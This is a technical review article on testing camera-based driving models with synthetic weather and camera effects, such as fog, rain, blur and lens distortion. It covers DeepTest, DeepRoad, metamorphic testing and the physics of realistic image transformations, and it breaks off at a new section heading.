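# Testing self-driving perception with synthetic weather and camera effects: DeepTest, DeepRoad and their successors

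## The driving models under test and the logic of testing with altered images

Testers use synthetic weather and camera effects to find faults in driving software that works from camera images. They take an image from an ordinary drive, alter it by computer to show, for example, fog or the view from a tilted camera, then run the software on both versions and compare the outputs. The original is called the seed image. Any operation that turns it into a test image is called a transformation, whether it is a formula or a neural network that generates pictures. Testers alter existing images because photographing every road in every kind of weather would cost too much.

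Two research tools established the method. DeepTest, built by Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) and presented at a conference in May 2018, alters images with operations common in photo-editing software. *DeepRoad*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, followed that September and used a neural network to turn images of sunny roads into snowy and rainy ones. Both tools tested small models that only steer.

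### From image to steering angle

A steering model is a neural network that takes camera images and returns one number, the steering angle. Each layer of the network multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Early layers respond to edges, later ones to larger patterns such as the outline of a road, and the last layer gives the angle. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It compares the network's angle with the one a human driver applied at that moment and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference.

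*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia that many later ones copied. DAVE-2 is a convolutional network (it slides the same small filters across the whole image) with nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. Nvidia had collected about 72 hours of human driving for it. Its steering output is the inverse of the turning radius, which is convenient because it is zero on a straight road. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

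Many self-driving systems instead use separate parts to perceive, plan and control the car, which *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls the modular design. A perception model may draw boxes around cars and pedestrians, or it may label every pixel as road, car, sky and so on, which is called semantic segmentation. Adding fog to an image does not move a parked car, so the correct box stays the same as long as the car remains visible. A steering model outputs only one angle for the whole scene, and that angle may not change when the model misses a pedestrian, so a tester who compares only angles can overlook the error.

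Either kind of model can be tested offline or in a closed loop. An offline test feeds fixed images to the model and scores its outputs. In a closed-loop test, the outputs steer a real or simulated car, whose new position determines the next image. Bojarski's team built an early closed-loop simulator from recorded video. It warped each frame to show the view from where the network's steering would have put the car, and counted a human takeover whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. Offline tests require far fewer resources, but they don't show how small errors add up, because in a recording the car is always where the human driver put it. Codevilla (2018) found in *On Offline Evaluation* that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how well they drive. DeepTest and DeepRoad are both offline, so when Tian and colleagues call many of the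 errors they found potentially fatal, they are inferring this from wrong steering angles on still images.

### The Udacity recordings and the contest models

Researchers needed driving models that anyone could download, and the online school Udacity supplied them. In 2016, Udacity launched an open-source self-driving car project and a series of public contests. The second contest asked entrants to predict steering angles from images, according to *Deep Steering* (2017).

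The training data consist of five videos totalling only 1,694 seconds, or 28 minutes, according to *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (Du, Guo and Simpson, 2019). The videos show divided highways, a two-lane road with very tight turns, heavy shadows and some traffic. Three cameras recorded 101,397 frames, about a third of them from the centre camera. The test drive has 5,614 frames, less than five minutes at 20 frames per second. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues found only sunny weather in the test images (*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, 2021), and Zhang and colleagues also list the training images as sunny. Nvidia's own recordings, by contrast, had included fog, snow and rain.

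The steering angles run from −1 to 1. Tian and colleagues take 1 to mean 25 degrees, the car's maximum steering angle in either direction, and most later work follows them. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) also treats the logged values as angles divided by 25. But Ul Haq and colleagues could find no explicit statement of the unit anywhere else, and *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) plots the same data as steering-wheel angles in radians. Every result in degrees from these data is therefore uncertain. If 1 means 25 degrees, an error of 0.056 is 1.4 degrees at the front wheels. If the values are in radians, it is 3.2 degrees at the steering wheel, which would turn the front wheels far less.

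Udacity scored contest entries by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. The winner, Komanda, scored 0.0512, according to *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (Oinar and Kim, 2022). By comparison, when Du and colleagues trained Nvidia's network on heavily rotated, shifted and shadowed images, it scored 0.19 on frames held back from the training videos, hardly better than answering "straight ahead" every time. Tian's team labels the contest scores as mean squared error, but read literally, a score of 0.06 would then mean typical errors four times as large. Between them, DeepTest and DeepRoad used five models from the contest.

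| Model | Contest result | Input | Network | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 2nd, error 0.056 | Differences between three consecutive frames | Three convolutional networks, merged at the last layer | DeepTest |
| Chauffeur | 3rd, error 0.058 | 100 consecutive frames | Convolutional network, then a recurrent network with a memory of earlier frames | DeepTest and DeepRoad |
| Epoch | 6th, error 0.08 | One frame | One convolutional network | DeepTest |
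| Autumn | No score on the final leaderboard | Optical flow, the apparent motion between frames | One convolutional network | DeepRoad |
| Rwightman | Ranked below Autumn and Chauffeur | Unpublished | Unpublished | DeepRoad |

Epoch's trained weights were not public, so Tian's team trained its own copy, which scored 0.10. Rambo works from differences between frames, so brightening every frame by the same amount cancels out, except where pixels are already at their maximum. A brightness test that is severe for Epoch may therefore have little effect on Rambo.

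These models differ greatly from the systems on the road in 2026. They have one forward view and do not control the brakes or accelerator, whereas even the research challenge that the robotaxi company Waymo set in 2025 supplies eight cameras covering the full circle and asks for the car's path over several seconds. The models also vary widely in size. In Towards Data Science's *CNN Model Comparison in Udacity’s Driving Simulator*, Epoch's developer puts a similar network at nearly 34 million parameters, over a hundred times as many as DAVE-2 has. Zhang and colleagues call the contest models "quite simple" and expect that a robust model trained on enough data would show dramatically fewer failures. The failure counts in the early papers are therefore evidence about a few contest entries, but the testing procedure carries over to larger systems.

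### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Any test needs a rule for deciding whether the output is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. Nobody can write down such a rule for driving. According to Tian and colleagues, completely specifying the right steering angle for every image would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver. The recordings help a little, because each frame comes with the angle the driver applied. But that angle is only one of several acceptable answers, and it wobbles even on straight road. Most importantly, drivers' angles exist only for scenes that were actually driven, so there is no recorded angle for a copy of a frame with synthetic fog added.

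Metamorphic testing gets round this by checking whether two outputs have the relationship they should. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 proposal by Chen and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues explain it with the sine function. Suppose a programmer wants to test code for sin(x) at x = 1.3 without a table of sines. Because sin(−x) = −sin(x) for every x, sin(−1.3) must be the negative of sin(1.3). The programmer runs the code on both inputs and adds the results. Any sum other than zero, aside from rounding error, reveals a bug.

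That equation is a metamorphic relation, a stated relation between the outputs on an input and on its altered version. In general, if *f* is the change to the input and *g* the matching change to the output, a correct program *p* satisfies

p(f(x)) = g(p(x)) for every x.

For sine, both *f* and *g* flip the sign. For a road image, *f* adds fog and *g* does nothing, since a road bends the same way in fog. If the model steers 5 degrees left on the seed image, it should steer about 5 degrees left on the foggy copy. If it steers 8 degrees right instead, the test is a violation, and nobody had to know that 5 degrees was correct. (Mirroring the image gives a closer counterpart to the sine rule: a left bend becomes a right bend, and the angle should change sign.)

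A violation of the sine relation proves a bug because the relation is a theorem. The fog relation is weaker because "same angle in fog" is a judgement about driving that holds only roughly. The tester must decide how large a difference to tolerate, and some violations will be false alarms because the model's behaviour was acceptable or the test image was bad. Passing either kind of test proves little. Code that returns 0 for every input satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x), and a steering model that always outputs "straight ahead" would pass every fog test that compares only its own two outputs.

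### DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepRoad

The first tool in this line, *DeepXplore*, used a different oracle. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), who presented it that October, compared the outputs of several models on the same image. If one model turns left and the others turn right, at least one is probably wrong. They trained three variants of DAVE-2 on the Udacity data and searched for image changes that made the three disagree. The search could brighten or darken the whole image, block part of it with a rectangle, or scatter small black patches like dirt on a lens. In one case, slightly darkening the image changed a model's decision from a correct left turn to a right turn, towards the guardrail. They also introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, to guide the search. The method needs several models for the same job and cannot detect a mistake that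 all of them make.

Kexin Pei and Suman Jana worked on DeepXplore and then on DeepTest, which replaced the cross-check with metamorphic relations and so needed only one model. DeepTest also widened the range of alterations to nine, including rotation, blur, fog and rain. Zhang and colleagues objected that the weather looked wrong. DeepTest's fog dimmed the image and mixed in something like smoke, whereas real fog thickens with distance. Its rain was a set of lines drawn over a sharp picture, with no water on the windscreen. They argue that when a model fails on such an image, it is hard to tell whether the model or the test is at fault. They instead used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their GAN learned what snow and rain look like from YouTube videos. By 2025, Song and colleagues had reviewed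 91 studies that use generative AI to test automated driving, most of which deal with whole traffic scenarios.

### Validity, correct answers and realism

The complaint about DeepTest's fog concerns realism, which is how closely a generated image matches what the car's camera would record in the same conditions.

One question is whether an altered image is valid, meaning that it has no damaging artefacts and still shows a scene the system ought to handle. That depends on the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, light and speeds for which the makers designed the vehicle. An automated car at Level 4 of the standard SAE scale drives with no human help, but only in designated regions or conditions. If those conditions exclude snow, even a perfect image of a blizzard is not a valid test of its steering. The Udacity models were trained only on sunny scenes, so a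 tester has to decide whether they were meant to handle snow before testing them on it.

The other is label preservation, which means that the correct output for the seed image is still correct for the altered one. Published studies differ on whether this holds for shifted and rotated images. Tian and colleagues expect the steering angle to stay about the same when they shift or rotate an image slightly. Bojarski and colleagues shifted and rotated images to enlarge their training data, but they changed the angle each time to one that would bring the car back to its proper position within two seconds. Du and colleagues also added an offset to the angle for each sideways shift. A shifted image can mean that the camera sits slightly off its mount, in which case the road has not moved and the angle should stay the same, or that the car has drifted in its lane and must steer back. The tester has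 to specify which event the image represents, because the pixels are the same in both cases.

An image can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Flat grey fog is unrealistic but does not move the road. A GAN can produce convincing snow while removing a car or a tree, a risk that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

### The difference from adversarial attacks

Altered-image testing is related to the better-known adversarial attack, in which someone computes faint noise, pixel by pixel, that pushes a particular model towards a wrong output while the picture looks unchanged to a person. One example in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* moves a predicted angle from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. The image keeps its correct label because nobody can see the change. Pei and colleagues regard this reliance on invisible changes as the method's main restriction, because a human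 must check each image once the change is large enough to notice.

Fog, rain and a tilted camera visibly change almost every pixel. Testers choose these changes because they happen on real roads, but must argue separately that the correct steering angle stays the same. A successful adversarial attack shows that some harmful image lies close to a harmless one, which matters if an attacker is looking for it, whereas a fog test covers a condition that the car will meet without any attacker. The two approaches overlap in DeepXplore, which follows the model's gradients exactly as an attacker would and only restricts the result to changes in lighting or blocked parts of the view.

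## Altering images by formula: camera settings, lens distortion, fog and rain

The simplest transformations are formulas that compute each pixel of the test image from the pixels of the seed image. They need no training data, and the same settings always give the same image. DeepTest uses nine of them: brightness, contrast, translation, scaling, shear, rotation, blur, fog and rain. Researchers have since taken better formulas for several of these from optics and atmospheric physics.

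### DeepTest's brightness, contrast and affine maps

A digital image stores each pixel as numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). DeepTest brightens an image by adding a constant β to every number, and raises the contrast by multiplying every number by a constant α. Suppose a lane marking has the value 160 and the asphalt beside it 80. Adding 50 gives 210 and 130, so the gap stays at 80. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 240 and 120, so the gap grows to 120. But multiplying by 3, the strongest setting that Tian and colleagues used, gives 480 and 240. The software cuts 480 to 255, the largest value the image can store, so contrast settings this high overexpose the image and the marking nearly disappears into the road.

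All of DeepTest's listed settings for brightness and contrast make the picture lighter. A negative β or an α below 1 would darken it, as at dusk or in a tunnel, but the published ranges include neither.

Translation, scaling, shear and rotation move pixels instead of changing their values. All four are affine maps, which send the pixel at column x and row y to a new position:

x' = a·x + b·y + c
y' = d·x + e·y + f

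The six numbers form a 2×3 matrix. The table gives each map's matrix, with a semicolon between the rows, and the settings from DeepTest's experiments. The last column lists the most similar event in a real camera.

| Transformation | Formula or matrix | DeepTest's settings | Nearest camera event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | v' = v + β | β from 10 to 100 | Stray light spread over the sensor |
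| Contrast | v' = α·v | α from 1.2 to 3.0 | Longer exposure |
| Translation | [1 0 tx; 0 1 ty] | 10 to 100 pixels, equally in both directions | Camera turned on its mount |
| Scale | [sx 0 0; 0 sy 0] | 1.5 to 6 times | Lens with a longer focal length |
| Shear | [1 sx 0; sy 1 0] | sx from −1.0 to −0.1, sy = 0 | Slight skew when a sensor reads its rows one after another |
| Rotation | [cos q, −sin q, 0; sin q, cos q, 0] | 3 to 30 degrees | Camera tilted sideways on its mount |
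| Blur | Four filters | Ten settings in all | Poor focus |
| Fog | Layered Photoshop filters | None given | None |
| Rain | Layered Photoshop filters | None given | None |

Most of the ranges extend from plausible changes to implausible ones. For a camera with a 60-degree view and frames 640 pixels wide, a 10-pixel shift corresponds to turning the camera by about 1 degree, which a knock could do. A 100-pixel shift corresponds to about 10 degrees, which would mean that the mount had failed. A 3-degree rotation might pass unnoticed in a workshop, but a 30-degree tilt would be noticed before anyone drove the car. A shear of −1.0 makes upright lamp posts lean at 45 degrees. Scaling by 6 and cropping to the original size leaves one thirty-sixth of the scene, which would not happen by accident with a fixed lens. Tian and colleagues accept that the correct steering angle is hard to define after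 a 30-degree rotation, and they filter out such cases before counting errors.

The rotation matrix in the table turns the picture about its origin, which in most software is the top-left corner. A 30-degree rotation therefore moves the top-right corner of a 640-pixel-wide frame 320 pixels vertically. To imitate a camera tilted on its mount, the tester has to turn the picture about its centre, which requires suitable values in the third column of the matrix. If the tester enlarges a frame without cropping it, and the driving software then shrinks it to the model's usual input size, the model receives almost the original picture.

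Shifts and rotations also leave blank strips where the seed image has no pixels. Zhang and colleagues count these black borders among the artefacts that real driving scenes rarely contain. A model may react to the border rather than to the shift or rotation. Cropping the seed and test images to the area they share rules this out.

An affine map also cannot reproduce the view from a car that has drifted sideways in its lane. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further across the picture than distant ones, but a translation shifts everything equally. DeepTest's translation therefore imitates a turned camera better than it imitates a displaced car. This supports Tian's expectation that the steering angle should not change, provided the shift is small.

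### Blur filters and Photoshop weather

DeepTest's four blur filters each replace a pixel with a value computed from the pixels around it. The averaging filter takes the mean of a square between 3 and 6 pixels wide. The Gaussian filter also takes a mean but gives more weight to the nearest pixels. The median filter takes the middle value, and the bilateral filter averages only neighbours of similar colour.

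Photographers use median and bilateral filters to remove specks of noise while keeping edges sharp, but an out-of-focus lens softens edges. Only the averaging and Gaussian filters therefore resemble a camera fault. None of the four filters blurs the picture in one direction, as a vibrating mount or a fast turn would.

Tian and colleagues created fog and rain by layering several Photoshop filters. For the method, they cite two online photo-editing tutorials, one on adding "dramatic rain" to a photo. They give no settings for either effect, so nobody can tell what visibility or rainfall the images represent, or make a version twice as severe. They concede that such images may not be exactly reproducible in reality, because of factors such as the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops.

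### Lens distortion

Tian and colleagues list camera lens distortion among the effects their transformations mimic. But affine maps, as they also note, keep straight lines straight, so such maps cannot reproduce the bending that characterizes lens distortion.

The bending occurs because a lens does not magnify the whole picture equally. *Dissecting Image Crops* (2020) describes the two common forms, barrel and pincushion distortion, with a formula in which the magnification depends on the square of the distance from the centre. The usual model adds a second term:

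r' = r·(1 + k1·r² + k2·r⁴)

Here r is a point's distance from the image centre without distortion, r' is its distance with distortion, and k1 and k2 are constants that depend on the lens. Distances are in units of the focal length, so r = 1 corresponds to a ray that arrives 45 degrees off the camera's axis.

With k1 = −0.2 and k2 = 0, a point at r = 0.5 moves to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.475, which is 5% closer to the centre. A point at r = 1 moves to 0.8, which is 20% closer. On an upright line half a unit to the right of the centre, the midpoint lies at r = 0.5 and ends up 0.475 to the right. The point 0.866 further up lies at r = 1 and ends up only 0.4 to the right, so the line bows outwards like the side of a barrel. A positive k1 bends it the other way and gives pincushion distortion.

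Lens distortion matters for steering because it can make a straight lane marking near the edge of the frame look like the start of a bend. The road has not changed, so the steering angle should stay the same. For a model that draws boxes around cars, the tester must move the ground-truth boxes with the same formula used to distort the image.

The formula works only over a limited range. With k1 = −0.2, r' stops growing at r = 1.29 and then shrinks, so the outer parts of a very wide picture would fold back over the inner parts. Within its range, the formula can be very accurate, and in *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022), a carefully calibrated radial model reproduced the distortion of a real wide-angle camera to within 1%.

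In *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception*, Mots'oehli, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply a fuller version to dashcam footage from South Africa, with six radial coefficients and further terms for lens elements that sit slightly off-centre or tilted. They first photograph a calibration board and remove the camera's own distortion. Otherwise, the test image would contain both the original and the added distortion, and the tester would not know the total. They also imitate hot, turbulent air by shifting pixels according to smooth random noise, and uneven lens material by bending the picture like a thin metal plate.

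Lens distortion rarely changes while a car is in use, so a realistic test simulates either a model used with a different camera from the one that took its training images, or a camera whose calibration is slightly wrong. In the second case, the software removes most of the distortion, so the tester should apply only the small distortion coefficients that remain.

### Blur from real lenses and windscreens

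Even a well-focused lens turns a point of light into a small smudge, called the point spread function. Software blurs an image by replacing every point with such a smudge. The usual model of poor focus is an evenly filled disk. Real lenses also have coma, which gives the smudge a tail like a comet's, and astigmatism, which stretches it in one direction. The smudge differs between colours, so edges gain reddish or bluish fringes.

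Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, tested whether the shape of the blur matters. Their benchmark, OpticsBench, covers four kinds of lens defect at five levels of severity. They describe each defect as an error in the light wave leaving the lens, built from Zernike polynomials, a standard set of surface shapes in optics. A Fourier transform then gives the resulting blur. They matched each blur as closely as they could to a disk blur of the same severity, so that the two differ mainly in shape and colour.

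The shape of the blur matters a good deal. A larger study, *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025), ranked 50 image classifiers by their accuracy under disk blur and again under each of the other defects. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order. A tester who tries only disk blur can therefore pick the wrong model for a camera whose main defect is coma.

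The same study also used realistic mixtures of defects. The researchers traced light through the published designs of 718 photographic lenses and chose 100 that cover the whole range of sharpness. They applied each lens's blur to everyday photographs and ran eight object detectors on them. The average detection score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 47.0 to 38.6. It was about 41 with the blur from the centre of the lens and 36 with the blur from near its edge. A pedestrian stepping in from the side appears near the edge of the frame, so the frame-wide average understates the effect of blur there. The lenses were not car lenses, the photographs in this experiment were not road scenes, and the calculation leaves out geometric distortion, flare and scattered light.

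Other evidence suggests that mild blur does little harm. *SS-SFR* (2024) applied Gaussian blur to Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated driving scenes. The blur cut measured sharpness from 0.245 to 0.119 cycles per pixel, yet the scores of three object detectors changed by less than 2%. The two results are compatible because the images, models and blur shapes all differ. But a tester who used only Gaussian blur might conclude that lens quality hardly matters.

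Any recorded seed image already contains blur from the camera that took it. Jakab, Deegan and colleagues (2024), in *Surround-View Fisheye Optics in Computer Vision and Simulation*, note that, strictly speaking, the tester should remove this blur before adding another lens's blur. Simulated images are cleaner starting points. Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025), in *SOLAS*, added a physical lens model to two simulated images from wide-angle car cameras. Their results closely matched those of commercial lens-design software, and sharpness varied between the centre and the edges, as it does with real wide-angle lenses.

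Many driving cameras also look through the windscreen, which is curved and so acts as an extra lens. Carmakers cannot fully control its curvature and thickness over the small patch in front of the camera. Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor (2023) studied the effect for the Volkswagen group in *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*. They took seed images from KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car's roof, with no windscreen in front of the camera. They then simulated many windscreens by drawing random amounts of defocus and astigmatism, each up to one wavelength of light. To check the method, they measured a real windscreen and found that its blur agreed well with the computed blur.

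They ran the altered images through a public model that labels every pixel, then repeated the test with an in-house model that also detects vehicles, signs and traffic lights, using that model's own images. Defocus hurt performance more than astigmatism did. The public model also became overconfident, because its accuracy fell further than its stated confidence. This is dangerous in a car that uses the confidence value to decide when to slow down or hand over control.

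The study also shows that the choice of severity scale matters. Carmakers have traditionally judged windscreens by refractive power, which measures how strongly the glass bends light. Some suppliers now specify how much contrast survives at a single level of detail. Neither measure predicted how well the models performed, but the Strehl ratio, which covers all levels of detail at once, did much better. Wolf (2023), in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*, also concludes that refractive power cannot capture a windscreen's relevant properties. A blur test that states severity in refractive power could therefore rank a harmful windscreen as mild.

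Windscreens also change after they leave the factory. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) lists ageing, windscreen heating, sunshine and rock chips among the causes, so a car that passes such a test when new may fail it years later.

### Dirt and drops on the lens

Cameras on the outside of a car, such as those used for parking, also get dirty. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) describes tyres splashing mud and water onto the lens and wind blowing dust onto it. In one example, a single large water drop strongly disturbs both object detection and pixel labelling.

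Dirt is hard to express as a formula because its outline and transparency vary so much. DeepXplore approximates it crudely with small black patches. Water is easier because a drop bends light predictably, and several research groups have computed the view through drops on a windscreen by tracing rays of light. *Let's Get Dirty* uses a GAN for mud because collecting enough pictures from soiled lenses is tedious. Researchers can also avoid simulation altogether. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) describes a two-camera rig in which the researchers dripped water onto one lens and kept the other clean, giving them a real seed image and a real test image of nearly the same view.

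The metamorphic relation is harder to choose for lens dirt than for blur, because the correct response depends on how much dirt there is. Both papers are about detecting dirt so that the car can wash the lens. A few specks shouldn't change the steering angle, but if mud covers half the view, the car should start the washer or stop relying on that camera. A model that keeps steering as before may be right only by chance, yet it would pass a test that requires the same angle at every level of dirt.

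### Fog that thickens with distance

DeepTest's fog, as Zhang's team noted, takes no account of distance. Real fog hides distant things because their light has to pass through more of it. If each metre of fog removes a fixed fraction of the light, then the share that survives a distance of d metres is

t = exp(−β·d)

where β measures how thick the fog is. (This β has nothing to do with the brightness constant above.) At the same time, the droplets scatter daylight into the camera and add a whitish glow. A pixel with the clear-weather value J therefore becomes

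I = J·t + A·(1 − t)

where A is the colour of the fog itself. An even grey layer uses the same t for every pixel, which would be right only if everything in view were equally far away.

Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the original contrast remains. For a visibility of 50 m, exp(−50·β) = 0.05, so β = 2.996/50, or about 0.06. The table shows how this fog, with a value of 220, changes a white lane marking (value 200) on asphalt (value 80).

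| Distance | Share of light surviving (t) | Marking | Asphalt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 1.00 | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| 10 m | 0.55 | 209 | 143 | 66 |
| 25 m | 0.22 | 216 | 189 | 27 |
| 50 m | 0.05 | 219 | 213 | 6 |

At 50 m the marking has practically disappeared. An even layer with t = 0.55 would leave a difference of 66 at every distance. A steering model could then still follow the distant road, which real fog would hide, so the test would be too easy. An even layer thick enough to hide the distant road would also hide the road directly in front of the car, which would make the test too hard.

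In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) used this equation to add fog to Cityscapes, a large collection of labelled street scenes. The resulting dataset, Foggy Cityscapes, has 20,550 images, of which 550 have detailed labels for every pixel. They kept β above 0.003 because fog by definition reduces visibility to less than 1 km.

Finding d is the difficult part, because a photograph does not record distance. Cityscapes has pairs of images taken by two cameras side by side, and software can estimate distance from the small differences between the two images. But these estimates contain large holes and errors, which would show up as patches of clear air or sudden walls of fog. To repair them, Sakaridis and colleagues first discard distances that are inconsistent with the two images. Then they divide the picture into about 2,000 small regions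 of similar colour and fit a flat surface to each region that has enough good measurements. They give every other region the surface of a similar one nearby. Finally, a filter aligns the edges of the fog with the edges of objects in the photograph.

Mots'oehli and colleagues, who work with ordinary dashcam footage, assume that distance rises steadily from 0 m at the bottom of the picture to 160 m at the top. This is reasonable for an empty, flat road, but it makes the roof of a lorry foggier than its wheels and almost hides a bridge directly overhead. These errors may have little effect on a steering model that relies mainly on the road surface, but a model that detects vehicles would be tested on physically unrealistic fog.

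Their paper also shows why testers should recompute published settings. It gives a fog coefficient of 0.0375 for a visibility of 100 m, but its own formula yields 0.030. The larger value corresponds to a visibility of 80 m.

The equation assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere and that A is the same across the whole picture. The first assumption is easy to relax. Mots'oehli's team varies the thickness with smooth random noise at six scales, from 4 to 128 pixels, which produces patchy fog with the same average density. Sakaridis and colleagues say the second assumption is generally valid only in daytime.

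Testers can also use the equation to calculate when an object has become too faint to count. A car 60 m away in fog with a visibility of 50 m retains less than 5% of its contrast, so a detector that misses it has made no error.

### Rain measured in millimetres per hour

Rain is harder to simulate than fog because the drops are large enough to show up individually in an image. *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) gives their diameter as 0.1 to 10 mm and their falling speed as up to 10 metres per second. Distant drops merge into a haze, and close ones appear as streaks.

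Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, compute both effects from a rainfall rate that the tester chooses. The haze follows almost the same equation as fog, with a surviving share of light of

exp(−0.312 · R^0.67 · d)

where R is the rainfall in millimetres per hour. They give no unit for the distance d, but only kilometres lead to sensible results. On that reading, visibility is about 3.3 km in light rain of 5 mm per hour, 700 m in heavy rain of 50 mm and 280 m in a violent storm of 200 mm. Even the storm hides far less of the road than the fog in the table above.

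For the streaks, a simulator calculates the position of each drop larger than 1 mm and how far it falls while the shutter is open. The program then picks the most similar streak from a database of 20 computer-rendered patterns, each with 10 variants because drops wobble as they fall. It stretches the pattern to fit the computed path.

A streak's brightness depends on its surroundings. A raindrop has a field of view of about 165 degrees, compared with 70 to 100 degrees for an ordinary camera, so it can be bright even when the road behind it is dark. The program therefore estimates the light arriving from all around the drop, including from outside the picture. It also blurs drops that are out of focus. After drawing the streaks, it restores the picture's original average brightness, because a real camera would lengthen its exposure under a dark sky.

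Very few drops need this treatment, because at a rainfall rate of 50 mm per hour only 1.24% of them cover more than one pixel. The rest form the haze, which DeepTest's rain lacks.

In a user study, people judged this rain up to 73% more realistic than rain from the best earlier method. Tremblay and colleagues then tested 13 published perception models on altered street scenes. Performance fell by around 15% for object detection and 60% for pixel labelling, and the error in estimated distances grew sixfold. A tester who looked only at object detection would greatly underestimate the effect of rain on the other two tasks.

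The papers differ on what counts as ordinary rain. Tremblay's team calls 100 mm per hour a typical autumn shower, but the 2019 paper puts moderate rain at roughly 10 mm per hour and heavy rain at more than 50. On that scale, a car that fails at 100 mm per hour has failed in a downpour. Because the method fixes the rainfall rate, a tester can at least report the rate at which the model starts to fail and let others judge how often such rain occurs.

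Synthetic rain also needs to move realistically between frames when testing steering models that use several frames at once, such as Rambo and Chauffeur. If the tester draws new random streaks on each frame, the drops jump about instead of falling, and if every frame gets the same streaks, they hang in the air. A simulator that tracks the drops over time can avoid both errors.

### Common Corruptions and severity levels

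Researchers often compare models using Common Corruptions, a fixed set of recipes for altering images that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. The version Müller and colleagues used in their experiments has 19 recipes, including changes in brightness and contrast, several kinds of blur, fog, frost, snow, sensor noise, image compression and spatter, each at five levels of severity. Other groups have since adapted the recipes to object detection and added versions that account for the scene's three-dimensional shape.

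With shared levels, laboratories can run the same test on different models and easily compare the results at each level. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, is 76.1% accurate on clean photographs. On OpticsBench, which copies the five-level scheme, its accuracy falls to 54.6% at level 1, 45.3% at level 2, 29.8% at level 3, 20.6% at level 4 and 15.6% at level 5.

But the levels have no physical unit. Level 3 fog does not correspond to a stated visibility, and it is not necessarily as common or as dangerous as level 3 blur. The levels can also be much harsher than reality. ResNet50 lost 21.5 percentage points at the mildest level of OpticsBench, but an average of 12.7 points with the blur of the 100 real lens designs. The second test used fewer categories of object, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an average real lens is gentler than the benchmark's mildest setting. Müller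 and colleagues (2023) describe their blur as an upper limit on what a whole image would show, though small, distant pedestrians might be affected that badly.

For a safety argument, "the model fails below 80 m visibility" is much more useful than "the model fails at level 3", because engineers can compare a visibility in metres with the operational design domain and with weather records.

### What the formulas control and what they omit

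The main strength of a formula is that the tester knows exactly what changed. If the steering angle stays steady at β = 0.02 and jumps at β = 0.03, the thicker fog caused the jump, because nothing else in the picture is different. The tester can then search between the two values for the point of failure and repeat the same fog on many other roads. Formulas also need little computing power. Müller and colleagues produced a million blurred images in about two hours on one desktop computer.

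The same regularity makes formulas easy for networks to learn. Mots'oehli's team trained networks to remove its synthetic fog and sun glare, and they restored unseen frames almost perfectly. Müller and colleagues trained classifiers on images blurred by their optical formulas, which raised one classifier's accuracy by almost 30 percentage points at medium severity. The gain was smallest for disk blur, the only blur shape missing from the training images. A developer who trains and tests a model on the same formula may be measuring how well the model has learned that formula.

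Formulas also keep everything in the seed image that they do not explicitly change. The Udacity recordings, for example, contain heavy shadows. The fog equation fades these with distance, but they remain clearly visible close to the car. In real fog there would be hardly any shadows, because fog scatters sunlight so widely. Sakaridis and colleagues address part of this problem by choosing suitable clear-weather images before they add fog.

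The standard fog equation cannot reproduce glare at night, because it has a single value for A, while headlights and street lamps make the fog bright in some places and dark in others. Mots'oehli and colleagues simulate sun glare with a formula that adds a soft bright spot, about 150 brightness steps at its centre, at a random place in the upper part of the picture. But the spot's position does not depend on where the sun really is, and the formula does not represent the headlights of an oncoming car or their reflection in a wet road.

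The fog and rain formulas also leave out spray. A lorry on a wet motorway throws up a dense cloud just behind its wheels, where a following car needs to see. The formulas spread droplets through the air regardless of traffic, so the air behind the lorry is no thicker than anywhere else.

The largest gap in computed rain is the road surface. Rain darkens asphalt and makes it reflect the sky and other cars' lights, which makes lane markings harder to pick out. A steering model could pass every test with computed streaks and still lose the lane on a shiny road. Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge that their physical method ignores wetness, reflections and clouds, so they first use a GAN to make the dry scene look wet and then draw the computed drops on top.

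## Generating weather with GANs and diffusion models

A GAN can make a dry road look wet because it learns from photographs how rain looks, so nobody has to write equations for effects such as reflections. The tester has less control, however, because the network may make any change that brings the picture closer to those photographs. Zhang and colleagues describe DeepRoad as the first tool to use a GAN for metamorphic testing of driving models. Researchers have since turned to diffusion models, which can generate conditions that the tester has no photographs of.

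### Translation without matching pairs

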